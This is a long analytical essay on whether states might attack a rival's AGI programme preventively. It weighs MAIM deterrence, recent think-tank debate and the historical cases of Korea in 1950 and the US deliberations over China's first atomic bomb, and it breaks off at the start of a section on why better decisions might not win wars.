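The best-known version of the argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They predict that states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They consider sabotage relatively easy, and say it could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

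MAIM is a theory of deterrence, so if it works, nobody has to attack. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* explains that a state which expects sabotage may give up its attempt at supremacy. MAIM's proponents want the United States to threaten rivals with sabotage and to build up its ability to carry out cyberattacks. They have described MAIM both as the situation the AI superpowers are already in and as one they expect to become the default once governments recognize it.

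The threat depends on a preventive motive. A leader will believe it only if the rival really would prefer a dangerous confrontation to subordination. (TIME's article uses the word "preemptive" for this sabotage, and Katzke and Futerman use it for an attack on data centres. Both are preventive under the definitions used here, because the target is a project that is not finished and no attack is imminent. The distinction would blur if the rival expected the leader to disarm it as soon as the project succeeded.)

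The analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is usually unmistakable. Under MAIM, a state has to act before it has suffered any harm, in response to something like a larger training run. Delaney thinks this allows salami tactics, in which the leader expands its computing power a little at a time and never gives the rival a clear reason to act.

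But vague threats can still deter. Delaney observes that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. A rival could also start small and escalate, which would show the leader where the limits were. Delaney sets out the possible steps in order of severity:

- cyberattacks on AI training runs and data centres
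- sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections
- frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across much of the United States

He expects the likelihood to fall steeply from the top of this list to the bottom. States already carry out cyberattacks on each other, so a crisis could begin with steps that neither government saw as acts of war.

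### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman see a similar danger in the proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia also understand it, and they have reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence. The assumptions that support racing therefore also give reason to expect an attack on the country in the lead.

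They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of great-power war, and reject all three. China might not realise how much superintelligence matters, but then the United States would have no race with China to win. The United States might keep its progress secret, which they consider unlikely for a project of that size. Or China might think its chance of winning was good enough to make an attack unnecessary, but that would require a race so close that neither side could risk slowing down for safety.

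Better security could give China more reason to attack, because if it could not steal American research, an attack might be the only way left to keep up. Strict security could also mean concentrating the project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy. If China could steal the research, it would have less reason to attack, but the United States would gain little from being first.

As evidence of behaviour, they cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues that simulates a race to superintelligence. The runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected a state that was behind to feel justified in attacking, because without a prior treaty protecting its autonomy it could see the other side's AI as a threat to its existence. The game is useful evidence that players given these incentives often choose to fight, but it probably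 overstates how often real leaders would, because players don't risk their own cities and a game about an AI race focuses their attention on the race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better to hold back. They describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

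With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than 50 percent. Their optimism therefore depends heavily on the low value they give to winning, which reflects the danger that the winner might lose control of its AI, or that the few people who controlled the AI might use it to end democracy at home. A government that dismissed those dangers would find restraint much less attractive, and its rival would have more to fear.

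### When an attack could look better than waiting

A state that attacked a nuclear power to avoid subordination might provoke a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman accept that full-scale retaliation would threaten a state about as much as a rival's superintelligence would, but argue that the state might expect a cyberattack or a conventional strike to stay limited, and might think the remaining risk worth taking.

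The table gives a rough estimate of the highest chance of escalation to nuclear war at which a limited attack is still better than waiting. It assumes that an attack that does not escalate has a 50 percent chance of ending the threat permanently and otherwise changes nothing.

| Chance of subordination if the state waits | If nuclear war is as bad as subordination | If nuclear war is three times as bad |
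|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 67 percent | 15 percent |
| 20 percent | 11 percent | 3 percent |

A government that was fairly sure it would be subordinated, and thought this at least as bad as nuclear war, would accept a large risk of nuclear war to prevent it, but one that doubted the danger and thought nuclear war clearly worse would need to be almost certain that an attack would stay limited. The figures also overstate the case for attacking, because most sabotage would only delay an AI programme. A six-month delay is worth much less than permanent safety, unless the two sides use the time to reach an agreement.

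Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack:

- Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction.
- Cyberattacks might not do enough damage.
- Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

They nevertheless think a state might take the risk, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

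Their first reason for doubt is the least durable. They acknowledge that the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. If AI systems keep taking over more of that work, policymakers will find it harder to dismiss the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and the second premise of the argument will become more plausible. The nuclear objection, by contrast, would weaken only if the AI lead began to threaten the nuclear deterrent itself.

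### Delaney's three claims

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides MAIM into three claims. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur. He notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia might have even more reason for sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. His probability for each claim assumes that the previous claims are true.

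| Claim | Main reasons for | Main reasons against | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence | A small lead could grow quickly; China watches American AI closely | Even an early superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence | About 70 percent |
| China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | China will not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China will fear escalation, may expect to catch up, and has no clear red line to enforce | About 60 percent |
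| The United States will back down to avoid a world war | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance; China may offer to slow down too | Washington may think China is bluffing, or move its AI work to protected sites | About 60 percent |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will in fact hold back American AI. His numbers also imply a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China carries out serious sabotage, and about a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down, though he calculates neither figure. The United States refusing to back down after sabotage is the most dangerous case, but it need not mean nuclear war, since China might have used only cyberattacks. Although these figures rest on one researcher's judgements and not on base rates, a 17 percent chance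 of that case is too high to ignore.

One of Delaney's objections is slightly weaker now. He wrote that attacking civilian AI projects with conventional weapons was far outside normal international behaviour, while cyberattacks were already routine. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that, in analysts' view, both the United States and Iran had attacked data centres in the Gulf. One of the targets handled the banking transactions through which Iran paid its Revolutionary Guard. Data centres are no longer unthinkable targets, but those attacks happened during a war that was already under way, and an attack that started a war to stop an AI programme would still be new.

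Whether MAIM is desirable is a separate question from whether it is likely. Delaney says its desirability depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. People who want MAIM to work might favour weaker security at AI companies, since a rival that can see what is happening and interfere through cyberattacks has less need for missiles. Those who want the United States to win a race would instead protect its data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

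### The CNAS study and the reaction to it

Most of these writers imagine China attacking the United States. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 CNAS study by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, considers US intervention against China. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends developing a way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for frontier AI systems, preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China. The study's summary does not mention military strikes. RAND already runs crisis exercises about AGI, which are described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025).

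Stokes also writes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. The rest of the argument depends on the premise that AGI would bring such dominance.

Stokes went further at an online event on 3 September. According to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (蕃新聞 [Yam News], 2026), he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. The measures he discussed reportedly ranged from diplomacy and cyber operations to physical strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese AGI. He acknowledged that such options could lead to full-scale war.

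Some of the headlines that followed were much stronger. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) announced a "crazy proposal" that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, presented a recommendation to study intervention as a proposal to carry it out.

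Other outlets attributed the discussion of strikes to the study as well as to the event. Wilkins attributes to the study the statements that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". Developpez's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. One online critic called the coverage propaganda and said that the word "bombing" appeared nowhere in the original. The word does not appear in the summary and recommendations on CNAS's website, but the press attributed its quotations to the study's main text. Even if every quotation is accurate, Stokes was asking the government to examine strikes as an option, and none of the quotations is a recommendation to carry them out.

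The milder version is still preventive, because it would target the source of China's future strength on the grounds that waiting might be worse. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to risk war between two nuclear powers over what a data centre might be used for.

The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war. Yam News reports that he wanted China to retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and against targets in the United States. He said his aim was to deter an attack. Hu holds no government post, so his article is not proof of what Beijing would do. But if China's leaders agreed with him, a limited strike would probably escalate, and the strongest version of the argument for attacking early would be much less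 persuasive.

### The EP-3 case beside an AGI case

The 2001 collision is a useful comparison because it was tense, involved a death, and included one demand with lasting military consequences, an end to surveillance flights. China could set that demand aside and still settle the rest.

| | EP-3 collision, 2001 | Crisis over an imminent AGI lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | The crew, the aircraft, an apology and surveillance flights | Whether one state could impose its will on the other for good |
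| What could satisfy the demand | A letter that said "very sorry" and the release of the crew | A pause, a limit or a sharing of power that the rival could check |
| Effect of delay | Time for tempers to cool and for diplomats to redraft the letter | The leader gets closer to the threshold, unless it pauses during the talks |
| Can the loss be reversed? | The crew and the aircraft went home, but the Chinese pilot was dead | Not if the advantage is decisive; possibly if the rival can catch up or steal the technology |

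The effect of delay may be the most important difference for the people managing the crisis. In 2001 the two governments argued over a few words for several days, and the balance of power did not change. In an AGI crisis, if the leading country kept training its systems during talks, its rival would have reason to suspect it of using the talks to gain time. The negotiators might need to agree on a pause in training before they could discuss anything else, and the leading country would have to give up some of its advantage to get one.

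The AGI column describes the crisis the argument predicts, and a real one would probably be messier. It might start with a cyberattack on a data centre or the death of a researcher, and the injured government would demand an apology, as China did in 1999 and 2001. Diplomats could settle that demand with a carefully worded letter while the training run continued.

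## The case that preventive motives are not new: Korea in 1950 and China's atomic bomb in 1963–64

China and the United States settled the incidents of 1999 and 2001 without changing the balance of power between them. Decades earlier, leaders on each side had considered using force before the other grew stronger. China sent an army into Korea in October 1950 partly for this reason. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear plants before it could test a bomb, but then let the test go ahead.

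### Mao's decision to enter the Korean War

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950 and nearly conquered it. The North Korean army collapsed after an American landing at Inchon in September, and in early October South Korean and then American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old line between the two states. They advanced towards the Yalu River, Korea's border with China. On 3 October China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. Two days later China's leaders decided to enter the war. They paused when Stalin would not promise immediate air cover, but Mao Zedong confirmed the decision on 13 October, and Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu on 19 October.

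Mao gave his reasons on 13 October in a telegram to Zhou, who was in Moscow asking for Soviet help. If China stayed out, he wrote, the Americans would reach the Yalu, pin down China's north-eastern armies and control the electricity supply of southern Manchuria, a centre of Chinese heavy industry. Zhou made a similar case to Chinese officials on 24 October, arguing that defending the river would take a great many troops, who would have to wait there year after year without knowing when the enemy would attack.

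In *Windows and War*, the political scientist Thomas Christensen links China's uses of force to how its leaders expected trends to develop. In his account of Korea, Beijing expected to be worse off later if American forces stayed on its border, because Washington could then choose when to attack. China's leaders therefore considered war in 1950 bad but preferable to a later war on American terms.

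An American promise could not easily have removed this fear. American officials said they had no designs on China, but President Truman had said in January 1950 that the United States would stay out of China's civil war, and in June he sent the Seventh Fleet to keep the Communists from taking Taiwan. There was also a commitment problem, because a promise to respect the border would have had to hold for as long as American troops stayed in Korea.

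Stalin put the preventive argument more bluntly in a letter to Mao in early October, which became public after the Cold War. If war was inevitable, he wrote, it was better to fight now than in a few years, when Japan would have recovered as an American ally and the Americans would have all of Korea as a foothold on the mainland. Stalin wanted China to do the fighting, so the letter is better evidence of what he thought would persuade Mao than of what Mao believed.

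Other historians emphasize different motives. Chen (1994), in *China's Road to the Korean War*, stresses ideology: Mao wanted to keep up the momentum of the revolution at home, help a fellow Communist state and challenge American power in Asia. According to *Sino American Preventive Diplomacy* (2018), Chen found that China's leaders had made their main decision to fight before Zhou's warning, and that Mao would have intervened anyway. Chen accepts that the warning may have been a last attempt to stay out of the war, but thinks it could also have served military preparations or political purposes.

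Kim (2018), in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited*, points out that Mao's decision to intervene dispelled Stalin's suspicions of China and became the cornerstone of a strong alliance with Moscow, though this may not have been one of Mao's reasons for intervening. An older view, associated with the China specialist Allen Whiting, is that China was defending itself against a threat that looked immediate. If Mao expected the Americans to cross the Yalu within weeks, his motive was closer to preemption than to prevention.

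Chen's point about timing counts less against Christensen than it may seem to. In August, when North Korea was still winning, Mao reportedly told colleagues that an American victory in Korea would make the Americans more of a threat to China. So he could have had a preventive motive well before American troops came near the border. The telegram of 13 October is also hard to explain by revolution or alliance alone. Stalin's hesitation over air cover had given Mao a good excuse to stay out, yet he went in, and he gave the border as a main reason. (He may have written partly for Stalin's benefit, since Zhou was still negotiating.)

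Mao's plan for the fighting fits the preventive reading less well. On 14 October he told Zhou that if the Americans stopped around Pyongyang and Wonsan, Chinese troops would dig in further north and wait up to six months for better equipment. He evidently thought time would help him once his army was inside Korea, whereas a leader who simply expected his position to weaken would see delay as harmful. Fear of a worse position later was probably one of several motives, and it may have been decisive in mid-October, when Mao was reconsidering intervention.

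### Kennedy's fear of a Chinese bomb

Mao authorised a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The next year he told party leaders that China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied (Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). American threats had helped to create the programme, which US officials later considered destroying.

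*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to reconstruct the American response to China's nuclear program. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst and most historically important event of the decade. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable. Later that month Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of a treaty limiting nuclear tests was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. He expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s onward.

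At that stage Kennedy's fear was mostly a judgement about the future, based on little analysis. During his first two years in office, nobody in the government prepared a comprehensive study of the likely effects of a Chinese bomb.

### The military options and the approach to Moscow

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to coerce China. It included sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on nuclear plants, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The chiefs did not recommend that the United States act alone. They warned of retaliation and escalation, and saw no guarantee that China would keep any agreement it signed under pressure. They thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet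 Union helped the United States.

Kennedy wanted that help. Soviet relations with China had become openly hostile, and Moscow had stopped assisting the Chinese nuclear programme. In May, Bundy asked the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to discuss the problem privately, but Dobrynin declined. At a White House meeting in June, the head of the American arms control agency said that Washington and Moscow could deal with China if they worked together, even if that took an "accidental drop" on its nuclear plants, presumably a bombing. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up a planned NATO missile force, which Moscow disliked because it would give West Germany a role in nuclear decisions.

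In July Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. On 15 July he instructed Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev showed no interest, saying that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained because those without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. Harriman came home with the Limited Test Ban Treaty but no agreement about China.

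The planning continued without the Soviets. On 31 July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack, and they finished the plan in December. The attack would have needed so many sorties that the Chiefs suggested looking into a nuclear attack as well. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, visited Washington and proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked him whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. Kennedy was wary after the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and he wanted better intelligence first. The CIA and Taiwan nevertheless set up a group to study the raids.

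McGeorge Bundy later dismissed all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But Burr and Richelson show that officials ordered contingency plans and approached Moscow. There is no record that Kennedy approved an attack.

### Robert Johnson's case for living with the bomb

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist in the State Department's planning office, wrote the first thorough analysis. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia for the foreseeable future. The United States could devastate China, while China could not reach the United States, so China would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless it came under serious attack. Johnson did expect political effects. China's neighbours might become more accommodating, and India might want its own bomb. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was impressed by the study. According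 to the State Department's *Highlights From Secretary of State Rusk's Policy Planning Meeting*, participants expected the immediate problems to be diplomatic or political rather than military.

After Kennedy's assassination in November, President Lyndon Johnson inherited the question. In April 1964 Robert Johnson completed a second paper on whether to attack. Johnson (1964), in *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, gave several reasons against it:

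- A successful attack would put the plants out of operation for perhaps four or five years.
- The United States could not be sure it had found them all. A more lasting effect would mean destroying laboratories, which satellites could not identify, and probably killing scientists.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan, which would force Washington to choose between escalating and accepting the damage.
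- Much of the world would see an unprovoked attack as aggression, or as an attempt by a white country to keep non-white countries weak.
- The Soviet Union was very unlikely to agree in advance, even if it would probably not fight over a limited strike.

He also saw reasons to act early. Once China had a stockpile, an attack would have to destroy aircraft and missiles as well as factories. After a first test, other countries would increasingly regard China as a legitimate nuclear power. A covert raid seemed to him the most politically feasible option, and he thought a team of a hundred men from Taiwan might do serious damage before Chinese forces destroyed it. But he preferred to keep that option for a case of Chinese aggression.

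### The decision of September 1964

By September, satellite photographs showed that China had nearly finished a test site at Lop Nur, in its far west. Rusk, Bundy, the CIA director John McCone and the defense secretary Robert McNamara met for lunch on 15 September. McCone wrote in his *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) that Rusk saw little use in learning the exact date of the test, because he thought it was inevitable and knew of no political step he would take in response.

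That day the advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than have the United States attack alone and unprovoked. They left open an attack if the United States and China were already fighting, and they wanted to ask Moscow once more about joint action. President Johnson approved, as Bundy recorded in a memorandum included in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001).

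Two days later officials argued about it again over another lunch, according to a memorandum by Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, thought his colleagues were looking only at the next few years. The Soviet Union had first tested a bomb 15 years earlier, and its growth since then had transformed American policy and defence spending. In another 15 years China might have crude intercontinental missiles and be more reckless than the Soviets. Rowen thought a limited air attack could destroy the two key plants and gain two to five years.

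Robert Johnson answered that China was far less advanced than the Soviet Union had been, and that the United States would have to repeat the attack. Walt Rostow, the head of State Department planning, argued that nuclear weapons had made the Soviets more cautious. When others said that Rowen had combined the best case for attacking with the worst case for waiting, he gladly agreed.

Komer's memorandum gives one reason to be cautious about the written record. He suspected that some of those present thought secret planning was under way, and he suggested that the best cover for such planning might be to announce a decision not to attack. In this case, the government did keep to its decision. On 25 September Dobrynin again refused to discuss joint action, saying that Chinese weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States, and China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16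 October.

American intelligence analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and believed that Baotou had a plutonium reactor, but the test revealed that the bomb used enriched uranium. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts had thought was behind schedule. A raid on Baotou alone would have left that plant running.

### Which reasons weighed most

Burr and Richelson write that Moscow's refusal effectively settled the argument, which is true of a joint attack. But the president had already ruled out an unprovoked American attack ten days before Dobrynin's last refusal, so there must have been other reasons for not acting alone. Moscow's earlier refusals also mattered, because they made any American attack riskier and harder to justify.

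The State Department planners saw little reason for preventive action, mainly because they expected only a small shift in power. In the small model, this means America's chance of winning a later war would hardly fall. A few officials even saw an advantage in a modest Chinese force, since it could threaten the Soviet Union without threatening the United States.

Some senior officials never accepted this. Bundy thought a summary of the planners' reasoning "defused the issue too much". In November 1964, after the test, McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear capability was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam. But neither man pushed through an attack, and the president did not want one. He was trying to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China, and he was running for election as the candidate of peace. The likely consequences of an attack probably mattered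 more to these men than any reassuring forecast.

Doubt about how long a strike would delay China's bomb made the risk of war harder to justify. Suppose the bomb would cause the same loss every year forever, and each year's loss counts for nine-tenths as much as the previous year's, as in the small model. A delay of four or five years then avoids 34 to 41 percent of the total loss, while a delay of two years avoids only 19 percent. The United States would have risked a war to avoid less than half of a loss that its planners thought was small.

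The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives Robert Johnson much of the credit. His work changed the discussion, but the title overstates its effect. It is unclear whether the president ever saw the April paper, although Rusk sent him a short summary. The president also had strong reasons of his own to avoid a war, and Washington had other options, such as trade controls, promises to protect Asian allies and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Rusk said in December 1963 that 95 percent of America's interest in such a treaty was because of China.

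### The Soviet soundings of 1969

In 1969, five years after China's first test, it was Moscow that sounded out Washington about attacking China's nuclear facilities. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March and clashed again in Xinjiang in August. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to such an attack. Washington did not encourage the idea, and in early September a senior official said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel grew into a major war. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant to attack. They also cite the journalist Patrick Tyler's argument that President Nixon seriously considered tacit support for a Soviet strike.

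The Soviet premier met Zhou at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks opened in October. China had not given up its bomb or slowed its programme. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger saw an underground test that September as a sign of technical progress. If the Soviets had aimed to stop China's nuclear growth, the talks should not have satisfied them. The soundings look more like a threat meant to bring China to the table, although some Soviet officers may have wanted the attack for its own sake.

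### The four signs in three cases

| Sign of a preventive motive | Korea, 1950 | Chinese bomb, 1963–64 | Soviet soundings, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders speak of the future balance of power | Yes, along with revolution and the alliance | Yes, mostly in private | Partly; the border fighting came first |
| No apology or payment could meet the demand | Yes; China wanted American troops away from its border | Yes; only an end to the programme would do | Yes, but talks calmed the crisis |
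| The target is the source of the rival's growth | Partly; China attacked an army that was gaining a position | Yes; nuclear plants | Yes; nuclear plants |
| "Now rather than later" | Yes, most clearly in Stalin's letter | Yes; action would be harder after a test | Weak; China already had nuclear weapons |

The Chinese bomb is the clearest case of a preventive motive, but it did not lead to an attack. Korea led to two years and nine months of fighting, but the preventive motive there is less clear. American troops were already advancing towards China's border, so Mao had an immediate reason to fight as well as a long-term one. We can therefore infer little from the difference in outcome about how strong each preventive motive was.

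### A motive that officials weighed and rejected

The United States and China did not have a crisis, in the usual sense, over the bomb in 1964. Washington made no public demand for China to stop, set no deadline and moved no forces into position for an attack. A list of past crises would leave out this case, in which leaders quietly considered an attack and dropped the idea, so it would give a poor estimate of how often preventive motives arise.

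Leaving out the atomic bomb case also affects the estimated chance of war, but in the opposite direction. The share of cases with a preventive motive that ended in war is half if both cases count and 100% if only Korea does. Two cases are too few for either figure to be a useful forecast. The bomb case should count as evidence about whether leaders act on a preventive motive, but it is much weaker evidence about how to calm a confrontation that has already begun, because no confrontation took place.

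The episode is also a reason for some caution about 1999 and 2001, because records of such planning can stay secret for decades. The public got some hints in autumn 1963, when the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote that Kennedy's inner circle had agreed in principle to stop the Chinese bomb by whatever means. But historians did not document the planning until 1988, and important records stayed secret into the 1990s. American files from 2001 could still contain private discussions of China's rise that differ from the public demand for the return of a crew and an aircraft. Those discussions would have to be quite striking to change the overall picture, since the United States settled for the crew and the pieces of the plane.

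The 1964 advisers were also willing to reconsider an attack if war broke out for another reason. Rowen suggested using a major flare-up in South-East Asia as the occasion, and Rostow thought Chinese aggression there would give the United States an overwhelming case. A government with a preventive motive can therefore wait to act until an unrelated incident makes action easier to justify. In an AGI crisis, a collision at sea might be dangerous even if both governments could settle it with an apology, because it could provide that justification.

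### What the 1964 reasoning implies for AGI

American analysts misjudged how China would make its bomb but correctly predicted what it would do with one, which mattered more. China did not become more aggressive in the way Kennedy had feared. It flew an intercontinental missile over its full range in 1980, about when Rowen had said it could, but he was less accurate about what the missiles would lead to. The Pentagon office where he worked had warned that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might mean 100 million American deaths, but China then had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States.

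A government worried about a rival's AGI could make the same mistake of assuming that a technical breakthrough will bring political dominance. But the reassuring conclusion of 1964 depended on facts that may not hold for AGI. The United States was far ahead, and Robert Johnson thought China could not become a first-rank nuclear power without first becoming a major industrial one. A state that had fallen behind in AI would have no lead to reassure it, although its nuclear weapons could offer some reassurance. The 1964 case is closer to the possibility Stokes raised in 2026, an American attack on Chinese data centres, if the United States was ahead at the time.

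The objection that a strike would only delay the rival may also be weaker for AI. In 1964 the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so delaying China's bomb by a few years would not have changed who was ahead. In a close AI race, a one-year delay might let the attacker reach AGI first, and if the first AGI brought a decisive advantage, the rival's later recovery would not help it much. But the rival could still have researchers and copies of its software in places the attacker had not found, just as Washington could not locate every Chinese laboratory.

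Kennedy's officials also had time to discover that their first fears might be exaggerated. Robert Johnson began his studies in 1962 and finished the paper on a possible attack in April 1964. When China tested its bomb six months later, it was years away from being able to threaten an American city. An intelligence explosion that took only months would leave a government much less time to commission such a study, debate it and change its mind.

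## The case that an AGI lead would not bring lasting subordination

Robert Johnson concluded in 1963 that a Chinese nuclear bomb would change less than Kennedy feared, and he was mostly right. Some political scientists now make a similar case about AGI. They doubt that it would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage or that the rival should expect lasting subordination. If they are right, a government losing the race would have much less reason to attack.

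Fearon, who explained why a declining state might fight, gives the fullest version of this case in his chapter for RAND. He does not think AGI would cause the kind of decline that matters most. He uses "AGI" broadly, for everything from current models to superintelligence.

### Why nuclear weapons limit the value of a lead

A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. If enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack, it has what strategists call a secure second strike, and invading it is extremely dangerous. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of the United States'. Despite American superiority in warheads, tanks and soldiers, North Korea is still not safe to invade and has not given up its weapons programme. So Fearon doesn't expect AGI to let one nuclear power conquer another, even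 if AGI brings enormous economic growth or highly effective drone swarms.

Nuclear powers can still fight each other. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state losing on the battlefield can keep bidding, and it may win if it cares more about the outcome. A state threatened with subordination would presumably care a great deal, so the AGI leader would find it hard to coerce that state on the issues that matter most to it.

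The leader could escape this situation only with a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon considers these possibilities by imagining that AGI could take control of another country's nuclear command system. That country could respond by disconnecting the system from outside networks (air-gapping it). He then imagines AGI getting around this by brainwashing or extorting the people who run the system, or even the country's leaders. Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do about that, but he also isn't sure that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

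Even if AGI made missile defence perfect, a state could still hide small nuclear devices in its rival's territory, just as smugglers already get large amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them. Fearon suggests it would be remarkable if AGI could detect all such smuggling too.

He compares this kind of debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI can have any power someone imagines, no policy can protect against it. The only rational response would be to destroy AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build AGI would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

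Fearon therefore suggests some limits that would apply to any AGI:

- **Physics.** AGI will not invent faster-than-light travel, for example.
- **Randomisation.** If a general privately flips a coin to choose between two attack routes, AGI cannot know the choice before the order goes out.
- **Complexity and missing information.** The outcome of a war depends on too many unseen interactions for anyone to collect the information needed to predict it.
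- **Collective decisions.** A brilliant weapon design still needs factories, and thousands of choices by people who want different things.

The third limit applies to a disarming first strike. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, without having tested the whole operation. If a strike needed a thousand independent steps to work and each was 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 percent. A real plan would have backups, but the attacker still could not be confident in its estimate of the chance of success, and a few surviving warheads could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

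The defender could use decoys to make its forces harder to target. If AGI made the oceans transparent, the defender could move its missile submarines into large lakes, out of reach of the ships that hunt them. Missiles that change course unpredictably would also be harder for a missile defence to intercept.

Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring a sudden military advantage large enough to justify panic, an all-out arms race or a preemptive attack. In the small model, the declining side fights because it expects the leader to concede nothing once the declining side has almost no chance of winning a later war. If Fearon is right, the weaker state's nuclear weapons protect its territory and government, so it does not have to trust any promise from the leader.

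He does think AGI could make nuclear forces less secure as states deploy them now, and that the effort to restore their security could be dangerous. One of his examples is nuclear devices hidden in a rival's cities. A government that found them might well treat them as a reason for war. His argument is strong evidence that a leader could not safely conquer a nuclear rival, but weaker evidence that the two sides would stay calm while the rival restored the security of its forces.

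### Why better decisions might not win wars

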